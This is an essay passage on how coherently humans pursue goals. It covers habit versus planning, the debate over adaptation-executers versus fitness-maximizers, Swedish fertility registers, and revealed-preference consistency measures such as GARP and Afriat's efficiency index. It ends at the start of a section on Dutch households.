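# How coherently goal-directed humans actually are

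## What it means to say that a person pursues goals coherently

People make plans that run for decades, but they also act from habit, change their minds and abandon their resolutions. Economists, psychologists and biologists have all asked how coherently people pursue goals, usually with different ideas of what a goal is. In the economists' sense, a person's choices are coherent when they fit together as if they all served one stable ranking of outcomes. This doesn't require the person to have such a ranking in mind or consult it before acting, as an ordinary drive to work shows.

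A woman drives to the office over the same bridge every morning. On Monday evening she hears that the bridge has closed. On Tuesday she sets off as usual, thinking about a meeting, and turns towards the bridge. At the barrier she stops, thinks of the tunnel and the next bridge upstream, guesses how long each would take at that hour, and chooses the tunnel.

She took the turn out of habit. A habit is a learned link through which a familiar situation triggers an action, regardless of how much the result is currently worth to the person. The junction triggered the turn, and what she had heard on the radio made no difference. At the barrier she switched to outcome-directed search, which means predicting the results of several actions and choosing one by comparing how much one wants those results. When the search covers a sequence of steps, such as the streets of a whole route, it is usually called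 planning. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes a similar case, in which people who have moved house can plan a new way home from work but may turn off towards the old address while talking to a friend.

Real drivers report much the same mixture. In *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* (Spiers and Maguire, 2008), twenty licensed London taxi drivers carried imaginary customers through a detailed simulation of central London, then watched the video and said what they had been thinking at each moment. The researchers sorted the 12,484 reported thoughts into categories, of which route planning was the most frequent. Drivers often re-planned after finding a street obstructed. But they spent more time "coasting", with no directed thoughts at all, than in any other state, and several spoke of automatic pilot. Drivers could report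 only what they had noticed and could put into words, so the study measures their awareness better than their brains' processing, a good deal of which may have continued when they reported no thoughts.

### Descendants, rankings and search

Writers often confuse three separate questions about the woman at the barrier: whether her behavior serves the "goal" of evolution, whether her choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes, and whether her actions resulted from a search for ways to reach an outcome.

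Evolution's "goal" is in quotation marks because natural selection has no aims. Some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, in that they adjust behavior until the world matches a state that the mind represents. Selection superficially resembles this process, and Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, describe how easily people confuse the two and conclude that organisms strive to reproduce as much as possible. A fitness maximizer would do this, choosing whatever behavior would leave the most copies of its genes in its present circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection instead built adaptations, features of body or mind that exist because they helped ancestors reproduce, and that these still aid reproduction only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones. On this view, the driver can plan her route perfectly well and still be an adaptation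 executor, a creature that runs mechanisms shaped by past selection whether or not they aid reproduction now.

More exactly, a person pursues goals coherently if their choices maximize a utility function, which is a rule *u* that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A person maximizes *u* if, from the set *S* of options open to them on each occasion, they always pick an option *x* for which *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every other option *y* in *S*. The same *u* has to work on every occasion. If the driver prefers the bridge to the tunnel, the tunnel to the ferry, and the ferry to the bridge, her utility function would need *u*(bridge) > *u*(tunnel) > *u*(ferry) > *u*(bridge), which is impossible. When preferences contain no such circle, the numbers only have to show the order of preference. They don't measure pleasure, and a person can maximize *u* without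 anyone knowing them.

The question about search, by contrast, concerns the process that led to the choice. An observer who knows only which road she took each day cannot infer that process.

### How the answers come apart

A simple rule can yield perfectly consistent choices. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, imagine a customer at a used-car lot who works through an ordered list of properties. At each step the customer discards the cars that lack the property, unless all the remaining cars lack it. The customer never weighs a lower price against a better engine. This procedure is a heuristic, a simple rule for deciding that ignores part of the available information.

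The economists proved that anyone who chooses in this way, from a list that settles every choice in finitely many steps, acts as if maximizing a utility function. A short list shows why. Suppose it has three properties, in this order: under $30,000, manual gearbox, Italian. Each car gets a 1 for each property it has and a 0 for each it lacks, and the digits, in the same order, form a binary number. A cheap manual Ford scores 110, which is six. A cheap automatic Fiat scores 101, or five, and an expensive manual Alfa Romeo scores 011, or three. Whichever of these cars are on the lot, the list selects the one with the highest number, because each property counts for more than all the later ones combined. Twenty properties are enough to distinguish about a million grades of car.

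The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd had contrasted "fast and frugal" heuristics with utility maximization, which they thought required superhuman computing power. Mandler and colleagues answer that checklists are a fast and frugal way to maximize utility. But their theorem holds only if the list is fixed. If the order of the properties changes with the buyer's mood, or with whatever the salesman mentions first, the buyer no longer has a single ranking.

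The car buyer may seem to search a little, since the buyer looks over several cars, so a medical rule that the same paper discusses is a clearer example. A doctor uses the rule to decide whether to give a young child with pneumonia a certain antibiotic. The doctor withholds it if the fever has lasted less than two days or the child is under three, and otherwise prescribes it. The doctor need not forecast what will happen to the child under either treatment. Whoever devised the rule had already thought about consequences, including the risk of bacteria becoming resistant, and the doctor's consistency comes from that earlier thinking.

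A person can plan skillfully and still have conflicting aims. Travelers who expect to want the late film on television normally ask for a hotel room with a set. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling reports that he asks for a room without one for that very reason, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. People put the alarm clock across the room on the same principle. These plans are competent and rest on an accurate forecast of the person's own later behavior, but what the person wants in the afternoon and what they want in the evening do not fit into a single ranking. An earlier essay, Schelling (1980), describes a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in disgust, swearing never to touch them again, and three hours later is out looking for an open shop.

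Schelling sees a conflict when a person wants now to stop themselves from getting something they will want later. Ordinary changes of mood do not count. Someone who wants different food at breakfast and at dinner has no conflict, because at breakfast they are content to have whatever they will want at dinner.

Any sequence of choices fits some single ranking if outcomes are divided finely enough. Someone who decides at noon to skip dessert and then eats it at eight is consistent if dessert imagined at noon and dessert on the plate at eight count as different outcomes. But if every such distinction is allowed, the claim that people are coherent excludes nothing. Anyone who tests for coherence must therefore decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same, and some disputes about human consistency depend more on that decision than on the data.

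Reproductive success is independent of both coherence and planning. Someone who takes a vow of celibacy at twenty and arranges the next sixty years around it may be very consistent and farsighted but will have no children. A newborn that sucks at whatever touches its lips helps itself survive without any plan. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, discuss an argument by the biologist Alex Kacelnik and two colleagues that economists' consistency rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behavior in animals.

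Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a person has found the best means to their ends. In February 2014 a strike closed part of the London Underground and forced many commuters to try other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems compared journeys before, during and after the strike. According to a University of Cambridge summary, which describes 20 days of travel-card records, about one in 20 of the regular commuters affected kept their new route when the strike ended. Those people had made the same choice every morning and gave it up once they had tried something else. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances most, so poor information was part of the problem. It is harder to say why the other 19 in 20 went back. Their old route may have been the best one, or they may simply have resumed it.

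### Describing a pattern and claiming a mechanism

Schelling writes that people behave "as if" two selves took turns in command, but he takes no position on whether two selves exist. Economists make the same reservation about utility. Their stock example is an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion and solved them before each stroke. This description may predict his shots very well even though he could not write down the equations. Similarly, leaves grow more thickly on the sunny side of a tree as if each had sought out the light, although leaves cannot seek anything.

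An as-if description is thus a claim about a pattern of behavior over some range of circumstances, and it only has to predict well within that range. A claim about mechanism is about what happens in the head between the situation and the action. The checklist theorem shows that the same as-if description can fit two different mechanisms, since a buyer who calculated utilities and a buyer who ran down a list could make identical choices all their lives. Tooby and Cosmides think this kind of correspondence still needs explaining. They compare it to the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic, which geographers could describe long before plate tectonics explained them.

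The mechanism behind an action matters most when circumstances change. A driver who acts from habit and one who works out the route each morning take the same turn until the bridge is closed. Researchers create such changes in the laboratory. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an action as goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value and also when the outcome no longer depends on it. Researchers test the first condition through outcome devaluation, making a reward unwanted and checking whether the person or animal still works for it. Drummond and Niv report that rats with moderate training at pressing a lever for food press much less after the food has become associated with illness, while rats with long training carry on pressing. An action that doesn't change may be a habit, but the subject may also have missed the change.

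### Stored values and internal models

Computer science supplies a more detailed account of what the two drivers might be doing. Model-free control means choosing by stored values learned from past reward, without predicting what will follow. Each action in each situation has one number attached to it, an estimate of all the reward to come. After the action, the learner corrects the number:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward received + value of the new situation − old value)

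The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected, and *α* is a fraction that sets the size of the correction. Choosing then takes very little computation, because the learner only has to take the action with the highest value. But each value is a single sum that doesn't record how much of the expected reward depended on the bridge, so the learner can't use news of the closure to correct it. The value of the turn falls only after the driver has taken it and reached the barrier.

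Model-based control means choosing by working out consequences from an internal model of the situation. A driver's model includes a map of which streets lead where and how much she wants to arrive. If she hears that a bridge is closed, she can immediately remove it from the map and work out a route using the remaining streets. This takes time, and the number of possible routes multiplies with every junction. London taxi drivers work with more than 26,000 streets. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, found that the drivers settle decisions at certain points of a journey early in their planning, and that the complexity of the paths predicts which points come first. Planning this way is an example of bounded rationality, which is decision-making limited by time, information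 and computing capacity.

Unlike someone following a familiar route, a traveler taking a detour must notice the change, stop the action already under way and choose another. The new route may also at first lead away from the destination, as Spiers and Gilbert (2015) point out in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*. They reviewed nine brain-imaging studies of people taking detours, and all nine found more activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during detours than in a comparison condition. This fits the idea that re-planning takes extra work, though the increased activity does not show what computation is behind it.

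Many authors use "habit" and "model-free" interchangeably. But in the older sense, a habit is only a link from a situation to a response, with no estimate of reward, so evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other. Habit and planning can also help each other. Kool (2018) gives the example of someone who checks the traffic reports before leaving work purely out of habit, and plans a better route as a result.

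### Which evidence bears on which question

Writers on artificial intelligence have given these old questions new interest by citing humans as a case in which selection for a narrow outcome, reproduction, produced general planners. Their inferences depend on whether humans are such planners and on what goals their planning serves.

Birth records and evolutionary theory can help us determine whether behavior leads to more descendants, but we can learn little from them about how people decide, because a couple may have four children by careful planning or without ever thinking about it.

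The main sources of evidence on coherence are spending data and choice experiments. A researcher can check whether any utility function fits a set of purchases made at different prices, and can also ask people who contradict themselves whether they regard the contradiction as a mistake. Even if a utility function fit every purchase, that would not show whether the buyers searched among their options or followed a rule.

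Evidence about search comes from devaluation tests, from tasks in which planning and repeating past successes lead to different choices, and from puzzles that show how many steps ahead people look. These mostly concern small problems that last an hour or less, and someone who plans well in all of them may still have conflicting desires about smoking. Diaries extend the evidence to everyday life but rely on what people notice about themselves. Studies that follow plans over months and years provide evidence about both coherence and search, but they are the hardest to interpret. A person who leaves medical school in the third year may never have had a stable ranking, or may have learned something about medicine, and dropout records don't distinguish these cases.

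## Evolution: inherited mechanisms and the number of descendants

In 1990 the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* carried a dispute over whether people behave in ways that maximize their number of descendants. Hardly anyone involved thought people do this intentionally. Some biologists and anthropologists held that the human mind adjusts behavior to present conditions well enough to come close to that maximum. Their opponents held that behavior comes from mechanisms that evolved under past conditions and may or may not still lead people to have children.

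In this dispute, fitness means reproductive success counted in genes. Biologists usually use inclusive fitness, which includes the copies of a creature's genes that its relatives pass on with its help. For example, an aunt who helps raise her sister's children adds to her own inclusive fitness.

### Why selection leaves mechanisms behind

Tooby and Cosmides note that people receive their genes at conception, before they meet any of the circumstances in which those genes will have their effects. The genes are common today because of how they affected earlier carriers in earlier circumstances. Differences in family size among people alive now will affect the genes of later generations, but they cannot explain the behavior of this one. Tooby and Cosmides compare biologists who study only present reproduction to geologists who try to explain the Grand Canyon by today's wind, which accounts for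 only the top fiftieth of a millimeter of some 3,000 meters of sediment.

Selection also works on designs rather than on individuals. A man who wins the lottery may raise eight children on the money, but his luck isn't part of his design and his children won't inherit it. A trait becomes an adaptation only if it caused those who had it to out-reproduce those who lacked it over many generations. The number of offspring one individual has is therefore a poor guide to how that individual works. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons gives the example of fever. Even if fever helps the body fight infection, the individuals with the highest fevers may leave fewer offspring than those who never fell ill.

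On this account, an organism inherits mechanisms that respond to cues. No mechanism can respond to the number of descendants an act will produce, because those descendants don't exist when the organism acts. It can only respond to something present that was associated with reproductive success in the past, such as a sweet taste. The mechanism helps reproduction as long as the cue has the same consequences as before, but it keeps responding to the cue even when those consequences change.

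In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated boys and girls were raised together in small groups from infancy. Tooby and Cosmides report that these children grew up without sexual interest in one another, and explain this by a mechanism that dampens attraction between people who spent their first years in close contact. Among hunter-gatherers, such contact was a reliable sign of kinship, and the children of close relatives run a higher risk of inheriting the same harmful gene from both parents. In the kibbutzim, the same mechanism dampened attraction between unrelated people who would have been suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that people maximize fitness would have to look for a hidden advantage in this avoidance, and could probably think of one. Tooby and Cosmides consider the search pointless, because the avoidance has the same explanation whether or not it leaves anyone with fewer descendants.

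They argue from this case that no creature could be an all-purpose fitness maximizer. Sexually avoiding childhood companions prevents incest in a band of hunter-gatherers, but in a kibbutz it rules out healthy matches, and a person may still be attracted to a sibling who grew up in a different group. A rule that worked in every possible environment could not rely on shared childhood or any other cue, because in some environment the cue would mean the opposite. Without cues, the rule could only choose at random. Symons compares a general rule of maximizing offspring to a chess program whose only instruction is "win".

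The argument is sound for every *possible* environment, but a claim that people maximize fitness need only cover the environments in which people have actually lived. A creature might have good enough cues, and learn fast enough, to do well in all of those. Since the discovery of heredity, a person could even adopt the spread of their genes as an explicit aim and use a textbook to work out how to achieve it. So an argument about all possible environments cannot settle the factual question of whether people come close to maximizing fitness.

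A total count of descendants is a weak test of any one inherited mechanism because it combines the effects of all of them. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before 1990, which seems to support the view that people maximize their number of descendants. Tooby and Cosmides answer that better food production, public health and medicine could account for all of this growth. With those in place, a population can grow a thousandfold even if most of its members' other mechanisms misfire.

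### Sugar, fat and tobacco

The standard example is the taste for sugar. For most of human history sweetness was a reliable sign of nourishing food, and people who sought it out ate better. The mechanism responds to sweetness regardless of how the food affects the person's health or number of children, so saccharin satisfies it too, despite providing no nourishment. Symons counts the taste for sugar as an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone now. He suggests that fast food, with its sugar, salt and fat, may reveal more about human appetite than the diets of hunter-gatherers do. Its sellers have, in effect, learned by trial and error which cues people respond to.

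Tooby and Cosmides wrote in a 1992 essay that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", the line from the essay that later writers quote most. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Adaptation executors* draws a testable prediction from this contrast. If taste maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. This has not happened, although cheeseburgers have been cheap for decades.

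Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about artificial intelligence, restated the point in a 2007 essay (reprinted on the website Read the Sequences). He compares taste buds to a toaster. A toaster's designer wanted toast, but the toaster contains none of the designer's intelligence and won't reshape itself if somebody pushes in a whole loaf. Nobody designed taste buds. People inherited them from a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. Yudkowsky distinguishes this history from both what a taste bud is and what it leads to today. A taste bud is a sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of the same food, and where chocolate is cheap it may lead to fewer children. He also writes that nobody who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This overstates the case, since eating one cookie has no measurable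 effect on how many descendants a person has, while refusing a host's cookies might have one.

One reader objected that the two descriptions don't compete, because an organism maximizes its expected fitness by executing adaptations, just as the chess computer Deep Blue maximizes the value of its position by executing instructions. But Deep Blue calculates a value for the positions it might reach and picks a move accordingly, whereas nothing in a craving for sugar calculates descendants. One can still say that the craving maximizes "expected" fitness, if the expectations are those that held in the ancestral environment. This leads to the same predictions that Tooby and Cosmides make, including the one about cheeseburgers.

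People may go to elaborate lengths to satisfy an old, simple craving. Symons cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that would last 12 hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, and Efe men with more possessions were more likely to obtain wives. The trip was therefore a bad plan for leaving descendants, though a competent one for getting tobacco. Smokers must at some point have foreseen that the eleven-hour day would get them tobacco, although those who made the trip often may have stopped thinking about it.

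### The case for flexible maximizers

In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), the biologist Richard Alexander argues that selection can also produce a general ability to weigh costs and benefits. People do much of this weighing by imagining how events might go, or by listening to what others imagine. They need not know that this is connected to reproduction, and what they consciously pursue may be several steps away from it. Reputation tends to bring power, power tends to bring wealth, and wealth pays for what a person needs to raise children. A man who cares about his reputation may sincerely deny that he wants descendants, but in Alexander's view this isn't evidence against the idea that his striving tends to produce them.

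Alexander adds that other people were the most important part of the environment in which the human mind evolved. Diets and houses have changed greatly, but people still deal with rivals, allies, relatives and mates. He therefore thinks that many writers exaggerate how far the human environment has changed since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

Others went further. Austin Hughes, quoted by Tooby and Cosmides, wrote that people can read their social surroundings, determine "with reasonable certainty" which strategy maximizes inclusive fitness, and adopt it. Paul Turke proposed that consciousness evolved to deal with the new social conditions that culture keeps producing.

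Most of the evidence on this side concerned who had more children. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon found that Yanomamö men in Amazonia who had killed had more offspring than other Yanomamö men of the same age. Two researchers who collected reproductive data on Tibetans concluded that marriages between one woman and several men promote reproduction under certain conditions involving farming estates, landlords and taxes. Symons doesn't dispute the counts, but he denies that they reveal much about the mind. Many different mechanisms could produce the Yanomamö correlation, and Chagnon assumed only that men copy successful strategies and pursue what their culture values. Symons also points out that landlords and taxes are far too recent for any mechanism to have evolved in response to them.

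The Tibetan case may support the behavioral ecologists more than Symons allows. If people do choose the marriage that leaves the most descendants under a tax system their distant ancestors never faced, some fairly general mechanism must be adjusting their behavior, even if it is only a tendency to copy prosperous neighbors. A single case could easily be luck, so the argument depends on how many such cases there are.

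Alexander also argues that nobody can observe a psychological mechanism directly, so researchers have to start with behavior and its results and infer the mechanism from them. He charges that Symons told others to study design but described no mechanisms in his own earlier criticism. Symons's 1990 article does propose some, including one that forms a person's standard of facial beauty by averaging the faces that person has seen. Symons calls this hypothesis rough and preliminary.

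Each side can explain away evidence against its view. When a behavior seems to reduce fitness, a behavioral ecologist can suppose that some hidden constraint made the alternatives worse, and Symons accuses Turke of doing so. But an evolutionary psychologist can just as easily suppose an ancestral environment in which the behavior increased fitness. Tooby and Cosmides reply that adaptations are themselves evidence of past conditions, as eyes are of light and immune systems are of disease. They think the reasoning stops being circular once researchers have more reliable inferences than unknowns. This is convincing for eyes, but much less so for jealousy or ambition, where researchers still disagree about what the mechanism is.

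### Planning for inherited goals

The two sides largely agree about planning. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people search for actions that will produce a particular outcome, and they regard this ability as an adaptation that let humans live in habitats where their ancestors could not.

They deny only that planning frees people from their evolutionary past. A planner needs goals and a way to recognize when they have reached one, or a useful stage on the way to it. Fitness can't be the goal because nobody can observe it when they act. The goals must instead be things that were correlated with fitness in the past, such as good food, sex or standing in the group.

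A planner also has to classify the situation, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that emotions do much of the classifying. No two evenings are alike, but a traveler recognizes each one as night, when enemies are hard to see, and thinks twice about setting out alone. In their account, someone who discovers a partner's infidelity becomes jealous, and jealousy brings new goals, such as deterring the rival, leaving the partner or becoming more attractive. It also prompts the person to go back over old memories. The person may then plan with great skill, but the emotion supplied the plan's aim and the sense of which facts matter.

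This account is much looser than the one about sugar. It implies that some ancestral cue lies behind every goal, but it doesn't predict which goals people will have. Someone who spends ten years on a problem in number theory is doing something that no Pleistocene ancestor did, and a desire for esteem explains little about why they chose number theory. Still, people who fail to maximize fitness can plan well for other ends, and nothing in the argument requires planning to be feeble, short-sighted or rare. Symons pictures humans as active assessors and planners. In a passage he reprints from an earlier book, conscious thought deals with the rare, the difficult and the future, while everyday matters become unconscious habit. The driver who turned towards the closed bridge and then worked out a new route at the barrier fits this description.

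The main disagreement is about what happens when an intermediate goal stops leading to children. If people pursue wealth because some part of the mind tracks whether it leads to descendants, they should lose interest in it, or spend it differently, once it no longer does. If they inherited a desire for wealth and standing for their own sake, they will go on wanting both. The fall in births in rich countries comes close to testing these two ideas.

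Symons thinks everyday knowledge is enough to settle the question. Most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they could, and they realize this because they know of couples with ordinary means who have very large families. Tooby and Cosmides add the case of the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families averaged more than ten children. Their success attracted little attention and no notable imitation.

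### Four generations in Uppsala

Defenders of the view that humans maximize fitness could argue that small families leave more descendants in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six, so the two might grow up richer, and their own children richer still. Something like this may have happened in harsher times. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and their later reproduction in three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The study could follow whole families because the law required parish clergymen to keep accurate registers.

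The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan expected no such payoff in modern conditions. He proposed that people evolved to seek wealth and status and to weigh them against family size, because until recently wealth and status predicted whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern labor market, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's skills, but nearly every child survives regardless of how much they spend. Seeking wealth and status then leads people to have small families without gaining more descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this hypothesis alongside a simpler one, in which selection never shaped minds to choose the best family size and contraception has separated sex from births. Low fertility is not adaptive under either hypothesis.

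Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested these ideas on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They knew the size of the family each person grew up in, and used national registers to find their descendants up to 2009. They lost track of about 4 percent of the original group.

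Coming from a small family helped people socially. Allowing for the parents' social position, the mother's age and other early circumstances, people from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. They also entered university much more often. The benefit was largest where the parents were already well placed. It was much weaker two generations later, but still detectable. The size of the parents' family explained 2.0 percent of the variation in education among the people born in 1915–1929, 1.1 percent among their children and 0.3 percent among their grandchildren.

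None of this led to more descendants. The children and grandchildren of people from small families were no more likely than others to survive to 16 or to marry before 40, and they did not have larger families.

Goodman and colleagues also examined how many children the people in the original group had themselves, which was 1.7 on average. If a middling number were best for the lineage, a graph of later descendants against number of children would rise and then bend downwards. To combine descendants of different generations in one figure, the researchers estimated each person's long-term fitness as

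*F* = Σ *r* × *v*

The sum runs over all the person's living descendants. For each one, *r* is the average share of the person's genes that the descendant carries, which is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. *v* is the number of further children that a Swede of the descendant's age, sex and present family size could expect at the birth and death rates of 2009. If a woman's only descendants young enough to have children are two grandchildren, and each can expect 1.6 further children, her score is 2 × 1/4 × 1.6, or 0.8.

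People who had more children had higher long-term fitness, with a correlation of 0.84. The relationship was nearly linear across the whole range of family sizes, including the largest.

The straight line does not prove that a given couple would have had more descendants if they had had another baby, because couples partly chose their family sizes, and those who had many children may have been healthier or had more help. But if growing up in a large family reduced people's own number of children enough to make small families the better strategy, the line should have bent, and it stayed straight for people from both higher and lower social positions. The study covers one part of one country, whose welfare state may protect the children of large families better than most, and the score assumes that the rates of 2009 will continue. Within those limits, the study is strong evidence against the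 idea that smaller families lead to more descendants in later generations.

### Income and present birth rates

Swedish men with higher incomes have more children. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022) uses tax and birth registers to compare total income with number of children for the Swedish population born between 1940 and 1970, leaving out migrants and people who died early. By the age of 50, men with the lowest total incomes had fewer than 1.5 children on average, and men with higher incomes had well over two. Among women born in 1940, those with higher incomes had fewer children, but among women born in 1960 the relation had become mostly positive, largely because women with very low incomes had few children.

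These figures don't show that a higher income causes men to have children. A good income may help a man find a partner and pay for a family, but fatherhood may also change how much he works and how his employer treats him, and poor health could reduce both his income and his chance of becoming a father. The study was designed to measure the net result of these influences, and it does that well.

The Uppsala families fit this pattern for one generation. Men whose parents had a higher social position had more children than other men, mainly because fewer of them remained childless. But their children did not have larger families than other people's children did.

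Alexander's link from status to wealth to children still holds in some places. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that in Japan, men born in 1971–1975 were more likely to have children the more they earned, although among women, those with regular jobs were the least likely to have any. In most rich countries during the twentieth century, people with higher incomes had fewer children, and that remains the broad pattern in the United States. Even the richest Swedes have far fewer children than they could afford. Among Swedish men born in 1950 and 1960, those with the highest incomes had about 2.5 children, roughly a quarter of the Hutterite average.

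A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size over the long run. In 2024 the United Nations put the world average at about 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below the replacement level. South Korea's average was 0.72 in 2023. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioral ecologists have tended to assume that people in industrial societies are unlikely to be maximizing fitness, because so many have few children or none.

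Of the two ideas about intermediate goals, the fall in births favors the inherited desire, because parents went on seeking education and income for their children when these no longer brought more descendants. People may still be adjusting flexibly, but to outdated cues. Turke and another anthropologist, Patricia Draper, suggested that prosperous women who live far from their relatives may feel poor, because the mind judges resources more by the number of supportive kin nearby than by money. Tooby and Cosmides call this hypothesis promising, although it came from an opponent. If it is right, these women adjust family size to their circumstances but underestimate how favorable those circumstances are.

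The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012), a summary of the Uppsala research, describes limiting family size as a strategic choice to improve the prospects of children and grandchildren. The registers show the improved prospects, but not why a particular couple stopped at two. The entries would be the same whether the parents had that aim, wanted time to themselves, followed their neighbors, or had trouble conceiving.

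Birth records can count against the claim that people act *as if* they were maximizing descendants, because that claim is about results. Symons's observation is more useful for understanding motives. A couple who know they could have another child and take steps to avoid it evidently want something else more. But it's hard to tell how much of their behavior comes from search. A woman may decide at 20 to finish her training before having children and take a contraceptive pill every day for ten years as part of that plan, though on most days she probably takes it out of habit.

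## Consistency of spending choices in experiments and shops

When someone spends ten dollars on a basket of food, anyone who knows the prices can work out which other baskets they could have bought for the same money. Economists infer that the person likes the chosen basket at least as much as the others. This idea, called revealed preference, goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. It lets researchers test whether purchases fit one stable ranking without asking people what they like or deciding for them what is worth buying.

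### Two purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a shopper buys only meat and vegetables. In January, meat costs 1 a kilo and vegetables cost 2, and the shopper spends 10 on 2 kilos of meat and 4 of vegetables. By June the prices have swapped, and the shopper spends 10 on 4 kilos of meat and 2 of vegetables. Each basket would have cost only 8 in the month when the shopper bought the other one, leaving 2 to spare.

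No utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both purchases. The January choice requires *u*(January basket) > *u*(June basket), because buying the June basket in January would have left 2 to spend on more food, while the June choice requires *u*(June basket) > *u*(January basket).

Purchases can also contradict each other through a chain of comparisons. Basket *A* is revealed preferred to basket *B* if the person bought *A* when *B* cost no more, or if a series of such comparisons leads from *A* to *B*. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if *A* is revealed preferred to *B*, the person never bought *B* when *A* cost strictly less.

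In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits a continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. If the function didn't have to rise, any purchases would fit, because the function could give every basket the same number.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, present the theorem in a form that shows where the utility function comes from. GARP holds exactly when one can give each purchase *t* a utility *u*(*t*) and a positive number *λ*(*t*), roughly the value of an extra unit of money at the time, so that every pair of purchases satisfies

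*u*(*s*) ≤ *u*(*t*) + *λ*(*t*) × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of purchase *t* − amount spent on *t*)

For the shopper, the part in brackets is 8 − 10 in both directions. So *u*(June) must be at most *u*(January) − 2*λ*(January), and *u*(January) at most *u*(June) − 2*λ*(June). Each basket would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. When suitable numbers do exist, the right-hand side for each purchase sets an upper limit on the utility of any basket, including ones the person never bought. Assigning each basket its lowest limit produces a utility function that fits all the purchases.

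*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) applies GARP to daily purchases and equates full consistency with perfect decision-making, though only in the as-if sense. When there are only two goods, as in most of the studies below, the test can miss circular preferences like the driver's among bridge, tunnel and ferry. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that in this case purchases satisfy GARP whenever no two of them contradict each other directly.

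### The size of a contradiction

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase in two years is enough to fail it. Researchers therefore usually report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they count a basket as passed over only if it would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the person spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear.

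In the example, the shopper spent 10 each time and passed over a basket costing 8. At *e* = 0.9 the limit is 9, so both comparisons still count and still conflict. At *e* = 0.8 the limit is exactly 8, so neither basket counts as strictly cheaper. The shopper might then like the two equally, which removes the contradiction and makes the index 0.8.

Another measure, the money-pump index, is the share of a person's spending that a trader could extract. The trader buys the January basket at June prices and the June basket at January prices, for 8 each. The trader then sells them to the shopper, who was willing to pay 10 for the January basket at January prices and 10 for the June basket at June prices. The trader pays 16, receives 20 and keeps 4, or 20 percent of the shopper's spending. This trader is hypothetical, so the index measures how badly the choices conflict, not how much money anyone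 loses.

The two measures match here only because the example is symmetrical. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) describes two purchases where one passed-over basket would have cost 80 percent of what the person spent and the other only half. The trader could extract 35 percent, but the index is again 0.8, because cutting the budgets by a little over 20 percent removes one of the conflicting comparisons, however severe the other is.

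Many economists say that a person with an index of 0.8 wastes 20 percent of their income. Echenique objects that waste implies a level of well-being the person could have reached for less, but no utility function fits these choices, so that level is undefined. On Polisson and Quah's more careful reading, an index of 0.95 means that some utility function makes every chosen basket at least as good as any basket more than 5 percent cheaper. But under any utility function, the person could have done equally well for almost 5 percent less on at least one purchase.

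A single bad purchase can thus determine the whole score. Echenique imagines two shoppers who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. At the example's prices, both score 0.8, although Alice is clearly more consistent.

### Dutch households dividing points

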